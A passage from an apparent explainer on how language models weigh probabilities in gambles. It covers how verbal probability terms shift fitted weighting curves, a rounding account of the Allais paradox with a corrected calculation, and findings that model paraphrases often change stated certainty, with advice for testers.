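| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.65 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.46 | 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Stating the safer option's probabilities in words made little difference except in Qwen2.5 7B. Doing the same for the riskier option raised γ above 1 in Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 14B, which reverses the human pattern, but lowered γ in Qwen2.5 32B.

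None of the 35 choices included a sure option, and no stated probability exceeded 90%, so the experiment did not test certainty directly. Extending the fitted curves shows how much the wording could matter. With numbers only, Qwen2.5 32B's curve gives a 99% chance a weight of about 0.98, so the last percentage point adds two points of weight. With words in the riskier option, the curve gives 0.91, and the last point adds nearly nine. This difference would imply that the wording more than quadrupled the certainty effect, but the lotteries did not cover this range, and the second curve also failed the standard for average error.

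The substituted words weren't always equivalent to the numbers they replaced. For Qwen2.5 32B, "somewhat likely" replaced 10% and "almost certain" replaced 90%, but the model's own equivalents for these terms were 46% and 97.5%. Wang and colleagues scaled such pairs to add up to 100%, which gave 32% and 68% for Qwen, 26% and 74% for Llama, and 22% and 78% for Mistral.

They refitted the curves using the scaled figures, so the change in odds isn't itself a mistake, but this assumes that the models scale the terms in the same way. For Llama, "almost certain" also stood for both 70% and 90%. When both options used words, Llama sometimes had to compare being "almost certain" to win $40 with being "almost certain" to win $54 or more.

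Qwen2.5 14B provides the cleanest comparison because its terms for 10% and 90% scaled to 11% and 89%. Its γ still rose from 0.90 to 1.74. This increase supports Wang and colleagues' claim that words with matching probabilities can change choices, although prospect theory described this model poorly to begin with.

GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the only models that could reason before answering, and the prompt told them not to calculate expected values. Wang and colleagues did not report these two models' curves for gambles that used words in place of numbers. It is still an open question how a reasoning model would handle verbal gambles if allowed to calculate.

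### How coarse words can produce Allais choices

Even when a prompt contains only numbers, words may create an apparent certainty effect if the chooser translates the numbers into rough verbal categories. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) make this argument about people in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*. They build on *Language-based Games* (2013), which defines a player's utility over descriptions of a situation. Two outcomes with the same description therefore have the same utility, and a player with a coarser vocabulary distinguishes fewer outcomes.

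Their example is the best-known form of the Allais paradox. The first problem is a choice between $1 million for sure and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is a choice between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Most people choose the sure $1 million in the first problem and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second, which violates expected utility theory.

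Now suppose the chooser sorts probabilities into a few categories and treats every probability in a category as the same number.

| Stated probability | Category | Treated as |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Certain | 1 |
| 95% to just under 100% | Near certain | 0.975 |
| 85% to just under 95% | Likely | 0.9 |
| Above 5%, up to 15% | Unlikely | 0.1 |
| Above 0%, up to 5% | Slight chance | 0.025 |
| 0% | No chance | 0 |

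In the second problem, 11% and 10% are both "unlikely", so the chooser sees the same chance of winning either prize and takes the $5 million. In the first problem, the 1% chance of nothing becomes a "slight chance" and counts as 2.5%. Capraro and colleagues give $1 million a utility of 1, $5 million a utility of 3 and nothing a utility of −10. The first line below is the gamble's utility with exact probabilities, and the second is its utility with rounded ones.

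0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 3 + 0.01 × (−10) = 1.09

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.025 × (−10) = 0.95

The sure million has a utility of 1. A chooser with exact probabilities would gamble in both problems, but one with rounded probabilities would take the sure million in the first and gamble in the second. This pattern does not require a special liking for certainty, because rounding enlarges a small risk in the first problem and erases a small difference in probability in the second.

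The calculation is flawed because the rounded probabilities add up to 1.025. Adding 10 to every utility should not change the choice, since the zero point is arbitrary. But it raises the gamble's utility to 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 13 = 11.2, above the sure million's 11, so the reversal disappears. Dividing the rounded probabilities by 1.025 fixes this. The gamble then scores 0.93 against the sure million's 1 on the original scale and 10.93 against 11 on the shifted one, so the chooser takes the sure million either way. With this correction, anyone who sets the utility of nothing at zero and gives $1 million more than 80% of the utility of $5 million will make the Allais choices.

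Capraro and colleagues expect nearly everyone to keep a separate category for certainty, which would produce a jump in value at 100%. The same reasoning implies a jump at the edge of every other category, which a simple preference for certainty doesn't predict. With the boundaries above and money at face value, a chooser would value a 94% chance of $4,000 at $3,600, and either a 96% or a 99% chance at $3,900.

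A tester could look for such jumps in a language model by finding the sure amount it treats as equal to each chance from 90% to 100%, one percentage point at a time. Extra weight on certainty alone would produce a single jump, between 99% and 100%. The boundaries may differ between models, so the tester shouldn't assume they fall at 85% and 95%.

Stating the probabilities in words is a poor way to run the test, because a prompt that calls both 11% and 10% "unlikely" removes the difference between them. The $5 million is then the better choice, and choosing it while also choosing the sure million no longer violates expected utility.

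### Models that change the stated certainty

Testers often want many versions of a question so that the result doesn't depend on one wording. A language model can conveniently produce them, but its paraphrases may change the probability. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in scientific and medical writing in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. In one case, a radiology report gave a lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and Qwen3 8B's paraphrase stated it as the explanation.

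Five models rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. A sixth model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each original with its rewrite, in both orders, and judged which expressed more certainty. When the models paraphrased the scientific findings, the certainty changed in 37.5% of GPT-5.4 nano's rewrites and 64% of Llama 3.3 70B's. When they rewrote the findings as news, the highest rate was 75%. Paraphrasing the radiology sentences changed the certainty less often, in 24 to 38% of cases.

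Most of the models were one and a half to two times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Repeated paraphrasing could make this worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Telling the models to preserve certainty reduced the changes but didn't eliminate them, and always taking the top-scoring token increased them.

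Judging certainty is subjective, so these rates are approximate. Belem and colleagues compared the model's judgements with those of 129 people on 240 pairs of texts. The people agreed only weakly with one another, but the model matched the group's average better than a typical individual did.

These sentences contained hedges like "may" and "suggests" rather than gambles, and a paraphrase is probably less likely to drop an explicit "99%" than a hedge. But a paraphrase that changed "almost certain to win $3,100" to "will win $3,100" would turn the gamble into a sure win. The model would then be right to take the $3,100, and a real certainty effect would disappear from the results. If the model instead read the phrase as 95%, a certainty effect would appear where there is none.

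A tester can avoid the problem by letting the model rewrite only the story, with placeholders for the options, and then having a program insert the amounts and probabilities. That doesn't help when a reasoning model restates the question to itself before choosing. If its reasoning is visible, the tester can search it for the original probability and set aside the replies in which the number or phrase has changed.
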